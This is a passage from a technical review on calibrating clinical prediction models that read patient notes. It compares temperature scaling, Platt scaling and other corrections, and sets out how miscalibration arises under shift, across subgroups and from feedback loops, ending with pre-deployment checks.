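|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.887 | 0.275 | 0.229 | 0.650 |
| Platt scaling | 0.887 | 0.084 | 0.132 | 0.407 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.871 | 0.077 | 0.127 | 0.611 |

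Isotonic regression has slightly better ECE and Brier scores, but its NLL is nearly as bad as the uncorrected model's. This suggests that it gives a few wrong predictions with probabilities close to 0 or 1. The researchers chose Platt scaling because their dataset was small and Platt scaling did not reduce AUROC.

With many classes, developers usually fit a separate isotonic curve for each, which leaves little data per curve. *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (Tomani, Cremers and Buettner, 2021) compared calibration methods on image networks. With ten classes and 5,000 calibration images, isotonic regression cut one network's ECE from 7.92% to 1.10%, compared with 1.37% for a single temperature. With 1,000 classes and 12,500 images, or about 12 per class, isotonic regression raised the ECE of all four networks whose uncorrected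 ECE the paper reports.

Ensemble temperature scaling is a more modest extension, with four parameters. It takes a weighted average of the temperature-scaled probabilities, the original probabilities and a uniform distribution. The first two rank the classes in the same order, and the uniform distribution adds the same amount to every class, so the predicted label cannot change. The uniform distribution also caps confidence, which a temperature alone doesn't do.

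### Errors that differ from note to note

Short notes or notes from unfamiliar specialties may need a higher temperature than the rest. Tomani and colleagues use a small neural network to choose the temperature for each case. The network takes the case's ten largest logits, passes them through two layers of five units and outputs one positive number. This number is the temperature, and all the case's logits are divided by it. The researchers fitted the network's 91 parameters by minimising squared error.

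Parameterised temperature scaling worked very well in experiments on image classifiers. For one network with 100 classes, a single temperature lowered ECE from 12.96% to 3.64%, and the parameterised version lowered it to 0.82%. For another network, a single temperature raised ECE from 2.98% to 5.91%, while the parameterised version lowered it to 1.43%. But these experiments used between 5,000 and 12,500 labelled calibration images, and most hospitals have far fewer labelled notes.

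In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) set the temperature from a generative model's internal representation of the text instead of from its logits. They fitted the method on general instructions and tested it on other tasks. On multiple-choice questions, ECE for a 7-billion-parameter chat model was 0.298 before correction, 0.270 with one temperature, 0.324 with vector scaling and 0.125 with adaptive temperatures.

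Most of that gain came from changing the loss. Xie and colleagues trained their method to spread probability evenly when the model's answer was wrong. With ordinary cross-entropy, adaptive temperatures reached only 0.226. They fitted the single temperature with ordinary cross-entropy, so it was at a disadvantage in the main comparison.

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), however, found that one well-fitted temperature calibrated other generative models better than more elaborate methods that adjust each token.

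### Screening papers for systematic reviews

*Temperature-based calibration of pretrained language models for automated systematic review screening* (Chan, He and Verspoor, 2025) tested both ideas on a task much closer to clinical classification. A systematic review gathers all the research on a medical question, and reviewers may have to read thousands of abstracts to decide which studies to include. Chan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and BioBERT, a version of BERT further pretrained on biomedical papers, to make that decision. Their data came from 8,608 reviews with over 540,000 abstracts.

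They compared a single temperature, parameterised temperature scaling and a new method that gives each review its own temperature. The new method represents a review as a list of numbers $\mathbf{x}$ and measures how far it lies from the centre $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ of the training data. It uses the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D = \sqrt{(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})},$$

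where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training data. Dividing by the covariance means that a given difference counts for more in a direction in which the training data vary little. The temperature then depends on $D$. If a familiar topic had a temperature of 1.2 and a distant one a temperature of 2, for example, a logit gap of 4 would give a confidence of 0.97 on the first and 0.88 on the second.

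Chan and colleagues compared the three methods by ECE and NLL, and all three improved on the uncorrected models. The single temperature worked best on topics like those in the training data. Parameterised scaling tended to overfit the validation data, although it had worked well on images. On unfamiliar topics, the distance-based temperature had the lowest calibration error.

Earlier results on BERT fit this pattern. Desai and Durrett report that the best temperature for each dataset was between 0.99 and 1.34 when the text came from the same sources as the training data. On text from other sources it was 1.41, 2.91 and 3.61, so a temperature fitted on text from the training sources would have been too low each time.

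A hospital could try the same approach with one temperature per department or note type. It can calculate the distance without labels, which helps when a new clinic starts using the model. But to learn how fast the temperature should rise with distance, it needs a calibration set that includes some unusual groups of notes. Distance also reflects only changes in the text. If a new treatment halves mortality while the notes read much as before, the temperature will stay the same and the predicted risks will be wrong.

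### Label smoothing

Developers can also try to prevent overconfidence during training. Label smoothing lowers the target for the true class from 1 to a number such as 0.9.

The cost is a built-in error. In a two-class task with a target of 0.9, the loss for patients with a true risk of $q$ is lowest at

$$p = 0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.$$

A true risk of 1% becomes 10.8%, a serious distortion for a rare outcome. Correcting a true risk of 1% would take a temperature of 0.46, and correcting one of 30% would take 0.78, so a single temperature cannot correct both.

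Desai and Durrett compared RoBERTa with and without label smoothing at this setting. The first three rows are test data from the same source as the training data, and the last three are related datasets from elsewhere. All figures are ECE in percent:

| Test data | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, scaled | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1.93 | 0.84 | 6.38 |
| QQP | 2.33 | 0.88 | 6.11 |
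| SWAG | 1.76 | 0.76 | 8.81 |
| MNLI | 3.62 | 1.46 | 4.50 |
| TwitterPPDB | 9.55 | 7.86 | 8.91 |
| HellaSWAG | 11.93 | 11.22 | 2.14 |

On familiar data, label smoothing made calibration three to five times worse. Given RoBERTa's accuracy, the formula (adjusted for the number of classes) predicts that confidence will be about eight percentage points too low on each of these tasks, which is close to the measured errors.

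Label smoothing helped greatly on HellaSWAG, where RoBERTa was overconfident and only 42% accurate. Because smoothing lowers confidence everywhere, it happened to offset much of the error. On MNLI, ordinary training with temperature scaling was clearly better. Label smoothing is therefore a poor default for a clinical classifier that will mostly process notes like those it was trained on.

### Ensembles and dropout sampling

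An ensemble's average prediction stays confident when its models agree and moves towards the middle when they disagree. If three models give a patient risks of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the ensemble's risk is 0.75. A temperature, by contrast, would treat that patient the same as one to whom all three models gave 0.75.

Chen and colleagues found that ensembles reduce uncertainty, and that prompts asking for several clinical predictions at once have a similar effect. The first finding led the CURA study to use ensembles. However, lower uncertainty does not necessarily mean better calibration, because a model can assign high probability to a wrong prediction.

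Dropout sampling, which the CURA study also tested, averages repeated runs of one model, so it takes less compute to train than an ensemble. The runs share most of their weights, so their predictions may differ less than those of separate models. That could explain why the ensemble had the better Brier score for death within seven days.

Neither method removes an error that all the models share. If class weighting makes each of five models predict 50% for a patient whose true risk is 1%, the average is also 50%. The developer still needs to use a calibration set to correct the averaged probabilities.

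### When the logits are unavailable

Some hospitals can use a model only through a company's interface, which may return a label but no logits or probabilities. The hospital can then prompt the model to output its confidence as a number. These numbers are often much too high, but a developer can treat them as raw scores and fit a logistic regression on a calibration set to predict whether the answer is right. This is Platt scaling with the stated confidence as its input. Isotonic regression can be fitted the same way.

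Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested this on generative models that answer questions about medical images. They used eight open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters and three sets of mostly radiological questions. All eight were overconfident, and larger models were not reliably better calibrated. The table gives the average ECE of stated confidence for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from five-fold cross-validation:

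| Questions | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (such as yes or no) | 0.243 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| Open | 0.419 | 0.042 | 0.035 |

Changing the prompt helped far less. The best prompt for stated confidence lowered ECE on open questions only to 0.356. The corrected figures may understate the remaining error, though, because with equal-count bins it was about 0.10 for both methods and both types of question.

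Correction also couldn't make the stated confidences better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On closed questions, their AUROC for this was between 0.52 and 0.60, and Platt scaling left it unchanged. A corrected confidence of 70% may be accurate on average but nearly useless for deciding which answers a clinician should check.

Byun and colleagues improved the ranking by giving the correction a second input, a score for whether the answer was grounded in the image. On open questions, this raised the AUROC of stated confidence by an average of ten percentage points across the eight models. For a text classifier, a comparable input might be how often the model gives the same label when asked repeatedly, but they did not test this.

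In a two-class clinical task, the developer should convert each answer to a predicted risk before fitting the correction. "No return" with a stated confidence of 90% becomes a risk of 10%, and "return" with the same confidence becomes a risk of 90%. Otherwise, errors for the two labels could cancel out, as in the 200-patient example in section one.

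## When is a well-calibrated model still unsafe to deploy?

Every correction in the last section fits a model's probabilities to one set of labelled notes. Even a perfect fit makes those probabilities accurate only on average, and only for patients like those described in the notes.

### A new hospital or a later year

Suppose a readmission model is calibrated at a hospital where 10% of patients come back within 30 days, and a second hospital with a rate of 5% starts using it. Suppose also that the notes of returning patients look the same at both hospitals, and so do the notes of everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given patient returns are lower at the second hospital by a factor of

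$$\frac{0.05/0.95}{0.10/0.90} \approx 0.47.$$

A predicted risk of 30% means odds of 0.43. Multiplying by 0.47 gives 0.20, or a true risk of about 17%. The AUROC would be the same at both hospitals, since the model ranks returning patients against the others just as well. Refitting the temperature wouldn't remove the error, because it only rescales the log-odds, and they need a constant shift.

The text can also change. An unfamiliar template or abbreviation may cause the model to make more mistakes without making its logits smaller, so confidence that matched its earlier accuracy is then too high.

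The most detailed measurements come from medical images. Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026), in *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, trained classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease serious enough for referral. They used 3,662 retinal photographs from an Indian eye hospital and left three pretrained image networks frozen, training only a small classifier on top of each. They fitted temperatures on the Indian data and applied them unchanged to 1,744 photographs from Brest in France:

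| Image network | Fitted T | AUROC, India | AUROC, France | Scaled ECE, India | Scaled ECE, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 1.11 | 0.985 | 0.915 | 0.014 | 0.109 |
| RETFound | 1.02 | 0.984 | 0.697 | 0.018 | 0.086 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1.28 | 0.981 | 0.745 | 0.022 | 0.149 |

In France, all three classifiers were overconfident by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points across most of the confidence range. Temperature scaling lowered the French ECE by 0.004 for MedSigLIP and 0.014 for EfficientNet-B0, and raised it by 0.002 for RETFound. The classifiers had needed little correction in India, so the temperatures fitted there were close to 1 and had little effect on the French predictions. Part of the French error may also come from the lower rate of referable disease there (26% compared with 41%), which calls for a shift in the logits rather than a rescaling.

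RETFound had the lowest ECE in France but the worst AUROC. Poyrazer and colleagues explain that many of its predictions were close to 0.5, where its accuracy was also close to chance. Its Brier score in France was 0.185, hardly better than the 0.193 it would get by always predicting the French disease rate.

Recalibration works much better with labels from the new site. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested blood-cell image classifiers on images from other sources. A temperature fitted on the original data lowered the average ECE on the new images only from 0.348 to 0.315, while one fitted on the new images lowered it to 0.070. The 0.070 figure is a best case because it uses all the new labels, but the study also found that a small labelled set from each scanner was enough.

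A temperature fitted on one dataset can make errors harder to catch when it is applied to another. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to a second. ECE improved marginally at best, and confidence in wrong predictions rose for all four combinations of model and disease. The temperatures were below 1, so they raised confidence in every prediction, right or wrong. A developer who checked only ECE could have taken the result for a small improvement.

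For clinical text, the best evidence on later years is reassuring. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, fine-tuned their model, Lang1, on notes from NYU Langone Health. They tested it on notes from 2024, later than any of its training data, and report low ECE and calibration curves close to the diagonal on all five tasks, including readmission and death in hospital. But these notes came from the same health system as the training data. For readmission at a Boston hospital, Lang1 fine-tuned on New York notes had an AUROC only 1.2 percentage points below that of Lang1 fine-tuned on Boston notes. This is good evidence that the ranking transferred, but AUROC does not measure whether the probabilities stayed calibrated.

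Other text models have lost much more performance at a new hospital. *Application of the Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Model* describes a BERT classifier that assigns injury codes to trauma patients. Accuracy fell from 89.7% on the original test set to 71.3% on 244 patients at an emergency centre in Chongqing, and AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.859. The study calls this strong generalisation, but if the model had been calibrated on the original test set and its average confidence had stayed near 90%, it would have been overconfident by about 18 percentage points in Chongqing.

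AUROC can also hold steady while calibration drifts. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* tested a frozen 2016 model, which predicts severe tooth loss from survey answers instead of notes, on later rounds of the same survey. By 2024, AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but ECE had risen from 0.007 to 0.035, and there were 79 cases for every 100 the model predicted. On a different survey, the same model had an AUROC of 0.868, slightly higher than on its 2016 data, yet there were 135 cases for every 100 predicted.

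A hospital can detect errors of this kind by comparing the average predicted risk with the event rate in its own recent notes. The distance-based temperatures in section seven could miss these errors. If the hospital has enough labelled notes, retraining the model may work better. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) studied classifiers of social media posts on platforms they had not been trained on. Temperature scaling needed 625 labelled posts from Reddit and 286 from Twitter, and when such posts were available, retraining restored much more of the models' ability to tell the classes apart.

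### Groups whose errors cancel

A model can be perfectly calibrated for a hospital's patients as a whole and wrong for every group of them. Suppose it gives 2,000 patients the same risk of 0.20:

| Group | Patients | Had the event | Predicted risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 120 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| B | 1,000 | 280 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Both | 2,000 | 400 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and still be unsafe if it underestimates risk in one group of patients and overestimates it in another group with the same scores. For example, if a hospital acts only on predicted risks above 0.25, it will help nobody in a group whose predicted risk is below that threshold, even if the group's actual risk is above it. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression cannot fix this, because they always give patients with the same score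 the same corrected risk.

Correcting a model's overall error can also make its error worse for one group. Suppose the uncorrected model gave everyone a risk of 0.25. Lowering it to 0.20 removes the overall error and brings the prediction closer to group A's actual risk. But group B's actual risk is 0.28, so its error grows from three percentage points to eight.

A model can badly misjudge a small group's risk with little effect on the average. Suppose it predicts a risk of 0.20 for a set of patients, and group B makes up 5% of them and has an actual risk of 0.40. The average prediction would still be correct if the other 95% had an actual risk of about 0.19. The model would then overestimate risk by about one percentage point for most patients and underestimate it by 20 percentage points for group B.

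*Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* reports a similar effect, though it does not describe its model as reading text. Platt scaling improved calibration overall but widened the differences in ECE between groups, particularly by sex and by residential instability. The study measures these differences as parity, with 1 as the ideal, and parity can get worse even when calibration improves for every group. For example, if one group's ECE fell from 0.10 to 0.03 and another's fell from 0.08 to 0.01, their ratio would drop from 0.8 to 0.33. Developers should therefore report each group's calibration error alongside parity.

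A shared correction works better when the model's errors are in the same direction for each group. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* examined a model in use at a large healthcare system, which is also not described as reading text. The model's calibration intercepts imply that among patients with a predicted risk of 50%, about 26% of Black patients and 24% of White patients were malnourished. Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, raised these figures to about 50% and 46%. The intercepts and slopes still differed significantly between the groups, but the calibration curves no longer did.

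Most subgroup evidence on clinical text models concerns performance in general rather than calibration specifically. In *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned NYUTron's pretrained weights to predict readmission from admission notes at four hospitals. The model generalised worse at hospitals with few training notes and for patients who were elderly, had many other illnesses, or had government insurance. The number of words in the note was also important. Fine-tuning separately for each hospital raised AUROC by 0.25% to 11.74%, with the largest gains where data were scarce.

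Rahman and colleagues also cite earlier results in which NYUTron did worse for Black patients and for patients over 80. The Lang1 study by Jiang and colleagues found moderate variation of the same kind in readmission predictions. These results don't show that the predicted probabilities were wrong for those groups. A model may rank patients over 80 poorly because nearly all of them are frail, and still predict the right average risk for them. But these are the obvious groups in which to check calibration.

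*Automated Prediction of Glasgow Coma Scale Scores From Unstructured Electronic Health Records* checked the calibration of a model that predicts a patient's level of consciousness from notes, using separate reliability diagrams for Mass General Brigham and the MIMIC database. Before correction, the model was overconfident at high probabilities. Correction brought the probabilities closer to the observed accuracies, but the Brier score for the pooled data stayed at 0.10, so the change would not have been visible from that score alone.

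Some hospitals don't record the groups they would need to compare. *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models* compared a classifier's performance by sex and ethnicity on 11,576 test reports. The registry had no data on ethnicity, so the researchers used software that guesses it from names. Wrong guesses can make real differences between groups look smaller. If the software put a fifth of group A into group B and vice versa, the actual risks of 12% and 28% in the table would appear to be about 15% and 25%.

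Evidence by language is weaker still, since Mariya's English and Arabic exam questions are not comparable.

A group comparison also needs enough patients. With 200 patients from group B, the 95% interval for their event rate would run from about 22% to 34%, just high enough to show that a prediction of 20% is too low. With 50, it would run from about 16% to 40%, which includes 20%, so the error could be mistaken for chance.

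### Confidence that doesn't separate right from wrong

Scaling can make a real model much like the base-rate model in section two, as it did with Jais on Mariya's Arabic questions. Qwen's confidence on the English questions was much more useful, even though its scaled ECE was higher. When Qwen answered only the 20% of questions on which it was most confident, its error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8%.

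Mariya also applied conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers large enough to include the right one with a chosen probability. To include it 90% of the time, Jais's sets had to contain 89% of the options on average, compared with 90% if the options were chosen at random.

Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) reported a more extreme case in *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*. They asked MedGemma, an open medical model that accepts images and text, to identify which of nine tissue types appeared in each of 10,004 small images of bowel tissue. Unlike a fine-tuned classifier, MedGemma had not been trained on labelled examples of this task, and it wrote its confidence in its answer as a number from 0 to 100. It was right only 40.6% of the time but gave 96% of the images the same confidence, about 95.

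Sinhal and colleagues converted each stated confidence to log-odds and divided the result by a temperature fitted on 8,003 of the images. On the rest, ECE fell from 0.553 to 0.106, but the fitted temperature was 200, the highest value the search allowed. Dividing by 200 moved every confidence to within 0.02 of one half. For example, a confidence of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94, which became 0.015, or a confidence of 0.504. The remaining ECE was therefore little more than the difference between 50% and the model's accuracy of about 40%.

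The search for $T$ ran to its upper limit because the model was wrong more than half the time, yet its confidence was never below 0.90. The best constant confidence would have been about 0.40, but dividing positive log-odds by a positive $T$ cannot give a confidence below 0.5. The loss therefore kept falling as $T$ rose, approaching its value at a confidence of 0.5.

Platt scaling adds a shift, which lets it reach 0.40. It lowered ECE to 0.010, which is excellent by the usual standards. But its Brier score was 0.240, the same as if every image had been given the average accuracy as its confidence. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence was 0.499 on these images and 0.528 on 7,180 images from other patients. Sending the least confident 15% of images to a specialist would have given the software an accuracy of 40.7% on the rest, compared with 40.6% on all of them.

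The failure depended partly on the prompt. Sinhal and colleagues had chosen their prompt for its F1, without looking at confidence. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning was less accurate but raised the AUROC to 0.61 and 0.63 on samples of the two image sets. Gemma 3, the general model from which MedGemma was developed, reached an AUROC of about 0.70 with the original prompt.

A fine-tuned classifier is unlikely to assign the same confidence to 96% of notes, because its logits differ from note to note. Its confidence could still be only weakly related to whether its predictions are correct. The same signs would show this: a temperature at the edge of the search range, scaled confidences clustered around one value, an AUROC for correctness near 0.5, and a Brier score no better than that of a constant forecast.

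### Superficial cues

A model can also be calibrated for a bad reason. Suppose a hospital's cancer ward writes a tenth of all discharge notes and uses its own header. Within 30 days, 30% of its patients die, compared with 3% elsewhere. A model that predicts risk based only on the header, giving 0.30 to notes that have it and 0.03 to the rest, is perfectly calibrated. If the hospital then adopts the header on every ward, the model will give every patient a risk of 0.30, although fewer than 6% will die.

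In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz argue that better-calibrated models may rely more on such shortcuts. They fine-tuned five language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight tasks such as judging film reviews and sorting questions by type. They found the three words that most influenced each prediction, and counted the prediction as a shortcut if those words were among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. More than half of every model's predictions on every task met this definition. Bihani and Rayz conclude that the models with lower ECE tended to rely on shortcuts more.

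Their own figures support this only weakly. The claim requires models with lower ECE to make a larger share of shortcut predictions. When the five models are ranked on both measures, this pattern is clear on two tasks (film reviews and grammaticality) and slightly reversed on two others (irony detection and question types). Three more tasks show little relationship, and on the last, news topics, all five models have an ECE of 0.01. With only five models per task, even the two favourable results could be chance.

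The ECE figures are also doubtful. On film reviews, the published numbers imply F1 scores between 90% and 95%, but ECE is between 0.44 and 0.47. Neither overconfidence nor underconfidence can explain this. An overconfident model's ECE cannot exceed its error rate, and because confidence in a two-class task is never below 0.5, even the most accurate model's accuracy could exceed its confidence by at most about 0.45. The calculation probably compared accuracy with something other than confidence in the predicted label. Grammaticality is also a two-class task, so both of the favourable results may be affected.

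The definition of a shortcut is also broad enough to include "awesome" in a positive film review, even though the word is a good reason for the label. In a clinical note, "hospice" would probably count as a shortcut for predicting death, although a physician would also use it to make that prediction.

The study therefore doesn't establish that better-calibrated clinical models rely more on shortcuts, but the header example doesn't depend on that correlation. ECE measures how well predicted probabilities match outcomes, not how the model arrived at them, so it can't reveal a shortcut as long as the shortcut still predicts outcomes. Developers can test for shortcuts by editing notes, for instance by deleting the header or adding it to notes from other wards, and checking whether the predicted risk changes when the patient's condition does not.

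### A thousand errors at 99% confidence

A perfectly calibrated model can still miss most urgent findings. Suppose a model labels 100,000 notes "no urgent finding", each with a calibrated confidence of 0.99. About 1,000 of those notes do contain an urgent finding. If 1,500 of all the hospital's notes contain one, the model missed about two-thirds of them.

If the label were "urgent" instead, the same confidence would mean 1,000 unnecessary reviews, which is a nuisance but much less dangerous. Calibration treats the two kinds of error alike. To decide whether a confidence is high enough, a hospital has to compare the cost of checking a note, $r$, with the harm of an error that nobody catches, $H$. If checking always catches the error, accepting a label without review is worthwhile only when $(1-c)H < r$, or

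$$c > 1 - \frac{r}{H}.$$

If a missed finding is as bad as 10,000 reviews, the model's confidence must be above 0.9999 to skip review. Few hospitals could verify such a number. Even with no errors in $n$ labelled notes, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 error-free notes, compared with about 300 for a rate below one in 100.

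The errors may also be concentrated in one group of patients. If a tenth of the 100,000 notes came from that group and the model was 95% accurate on them, the group would account for 500 of the 1,000 errors. Accuracy would be 99.4% for everyone else and still 99% overall.

Errors can also cluster by disease, as with the 12 cancers labelled as harmless cysts in section six's mouth-lesion study. When Poyrazer and colleagues used their three classifiers to grade eye disease on a five-point scale, two recognised none of the 270 French images of mild disease. To find such clusters, developers have to read the model's confident errors and sort them by what the patient actually had.

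### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A readmission model learns from patients who received the care their hospital gave at the time. If clinicians use the model to change that care, the outcomes change too. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can harm patients this way while its predictions still seem good.

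Their main example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital that used to treat everyone starts using a model to select only those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average, so they no longer get the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients it was helping.

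Suppose there are equal numbers of patients with each type of tumour, and radiotherapy extends life only for those with fast-growing ones. Survival at six months might look like this:

| | Predicted | Before (everyone treated) | After (only slow-growing tumours treated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| AUROC | | 0.60 | 0.68 |

For every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 15 more die within six months. AUROC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart and the model still ranks them in the right order. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would conclude that the model had improved. In simulations that did not assume extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised AUROC by more than 0.1.

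Calibration does reveal a change, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 25% now survive. But recalibrating the model, the obvious response, would make matters worse. Its prediction for these patients would fall to 25%, and withholding treatment from them would seem even more justified.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar problem with ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. In its hypothetical example, a hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. Without the machine, fewer of them may survive. If ECMO later improves enough to help them, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive it.

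A model can also appear poorly calibrated because it helps patients. Suppose 30% of a group of patients would return to hospital without follow-up, the model predicts this correctly, and nurses call each of them after discharge. If the calls cut the rate to 20%, the model will appear to overestimate risk. Its AUROC may fall too, because the high-risk patients' readmission rate is now closer to everyone else's. Withdrawing the model for poor performance, or recalibrating it until those patients fell below the threshold for a call, would undo the benefit.

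van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it made no difference to the outcome it predicts. In their setting, the model divides patients into two groups, as in the table, and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Calibration before deployment means that each group's predicted risk equals its old event rate, and calibration afterward means that it equals the new one. The old and new rates must therefore be the same. For any group whose treatment changed, this is possible only if the treatment has no effect on the outcome.

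Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model useless for treatment decisions, which goes a little too far. If radiotherapy didn't extend life for one group, withholding it would leave survival unchanged but spare those patients the side effects. The proof also depends on having only two groups. In a model that reads notes, many different patients share the same predicted risk, so a policy that helped some and harmed others could leave the average outcome unchanged, and the model would still look calibrated. They leave these more complex settings to future work.

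The argument applies to models that predict outcomes clinicians can influence, such as death or readmission. It doesn't apply to a classifier that labels what a note already contains, such as the eviction classifier in section five, because acting on the label doesn't change whether it was correct.

Better prediction metrics do not show whether a model helps patients, since good and bad policies can change those metrics in the same direction. Comparing patient outcomes before and after deployment is more direct, but other changes at the hospital may explain a difference. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which caregivers get access to the model, then compare outcomes for patients of caregivers with and without access.

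## What should be checked before deployment?

A randomised trial takes months and many patients. Before starting one, a hospital can use labelled notes to rule out many of the failures described in the last section.

The developers should first write down which patients the model is for, what action a high predicted risk will trigger, which groups they will compare and what result would stop the launch. If they choose the groups and measures after testing, they will probably find some on which the model looks good by chance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) that companies fix their statistical analysis in advance, including the subgroup comparisons, according to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025).

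### Split the notes by patient and by time

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, defines test data as sharing no patients with the training data. The test notes should also be later than the training notes, because the deployed model will only process notes written after its training.

Keeping each patient's notes in only one set can conflict with testing on later notes than those used for training. Suppose a hospital trains on notes from 2022 and 2023 and tests on notes from 2024, and some patients have notes from both periods. Dropping those patients from the test set would remove many of the chronically ill, who return most often. Dropping them from the training set would remove people because they later returned, so the model would learn too low a readmission rate.

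A cleaner method is to first assign each patient at random to training, calibration or testing. The developers then use only the 2022 and 2023 notes of the training patients, the early 2024 notes of the calibration patients and the late 2024 notes of the test patients. This discards some notes, but each set still represents the patients of its period.

The FDA draft says that test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. That suits a company selling to many hospitals, but a hospital that will use the model only on its own patients learns more from its own recent notes. The draft allows developers to clean training data, but in either case test notes should go through only the processing that notes will get in use.

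### Fit the temperature and count the errors

The developers fit $T$ on the calibration set and report results only from the test set. Before they rely on the fitted value, they should count the model's errors on the calibration notes, because a set with few or no errors can give a badly wrong temperature, as shown in section five.

A simple case shows how many are enough. If every note has the same logit gap and the model makes $E$ errors, the log-odds of the corrected confidence have a standard error of roughly $1/\sqrt{E}$. For a model that is right 95% of the time, this gives:

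| Errors in the calibration set | Notes | 95% interval for the corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 500 | 0.927 to 0.966 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.940 to 0.959 |
| 400 | 8,000 | 0.945 to 0.955 |

About 100 model errors is a reasonable target for a validation set. A model that is right 98% of the time would need 5,000 notes to make that many. The eviction study in section five had roughly 200 errors among about 1,000 validation mentions because its encoder was about 80% accurate.

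The developers should also fit Platt scaling on the same notes. If the fitted intercept is clearly different from zero, temperature scaling alone will leave the predicted risks too high or too low for everyone.

### Check that the test set has enough events

The usual advice bases the size of the test set on the number of patients who have the event. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider such rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on the spread of the predicted risks.

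Their example is a model that predicts whether patients admitted with covid-19 will deteriorate, which happens to 43% of them. They simulated test sets of different sizes, assuming that the model was perfectly calibrated, and drew a calibration curve for each. The last column shows how far apart these curves were over most of the risk range:

| Events | Patients | Spread in observed risk |
|---|---|---|
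| 100 | 233 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 200 | 466 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| 408 | 949 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 918 | 2,137 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

With 100 events, a perfectly calibrated model could easily look badly miscalibrated. Riley and colleagues chose a sample of 949 patients, which gives a 95% interval for the calibration slope that is 0.3 wide. They would have needed only 347 patients to measure AUROC with the precision they wanted.

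The slope is $1/T$, so the same calculation gives the precision of the temperature estimate. A slope interval of 0.85 to 1.15 corresponds to a temperature between 0.87 and 1.18. Scaling could therefore change a confidence of 0.95 to anything from 0.92 to 0.97.

The number of events needed differs between models. Riley and colleagues describe a shortcut for developers who know only the AUROC and the event rate, though they recommend it only as a last resort. It assumes that the log-odds are normally distributed, with the same spread, in patients with the event and in patients without it. For a model like NYUTron, with an AUROC of 0.787 and a readmission rate of 11%, the shortcut gives about 210 events in 1,900 patients. With that sample, the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions would still be uncertain by about 13% in either direction.

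At a minimum, Riley and colleagues want the calibration curve to be precise around the risks at which clinicians will act. If clinicians will act at a risk of 5%, the developers need many patients with predicted risks near 5%. With 200 such patients and 10 events, the 95% interval for their true risk is 2.7% to 9.0%. With 1,000 patients and 50 events, it narrows to 3.8% to 6.5%.

### Report intervals for everything

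Developers can get confidence intervals with the bootstrap, the method of resampling the test set described in section two. They draw a few thousand new samples and compute each measure on every sample. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a measure are the ends of its 95% interval. Andersen and colleagues took these percentiles from 5,000 draws when they compared resampling methods.

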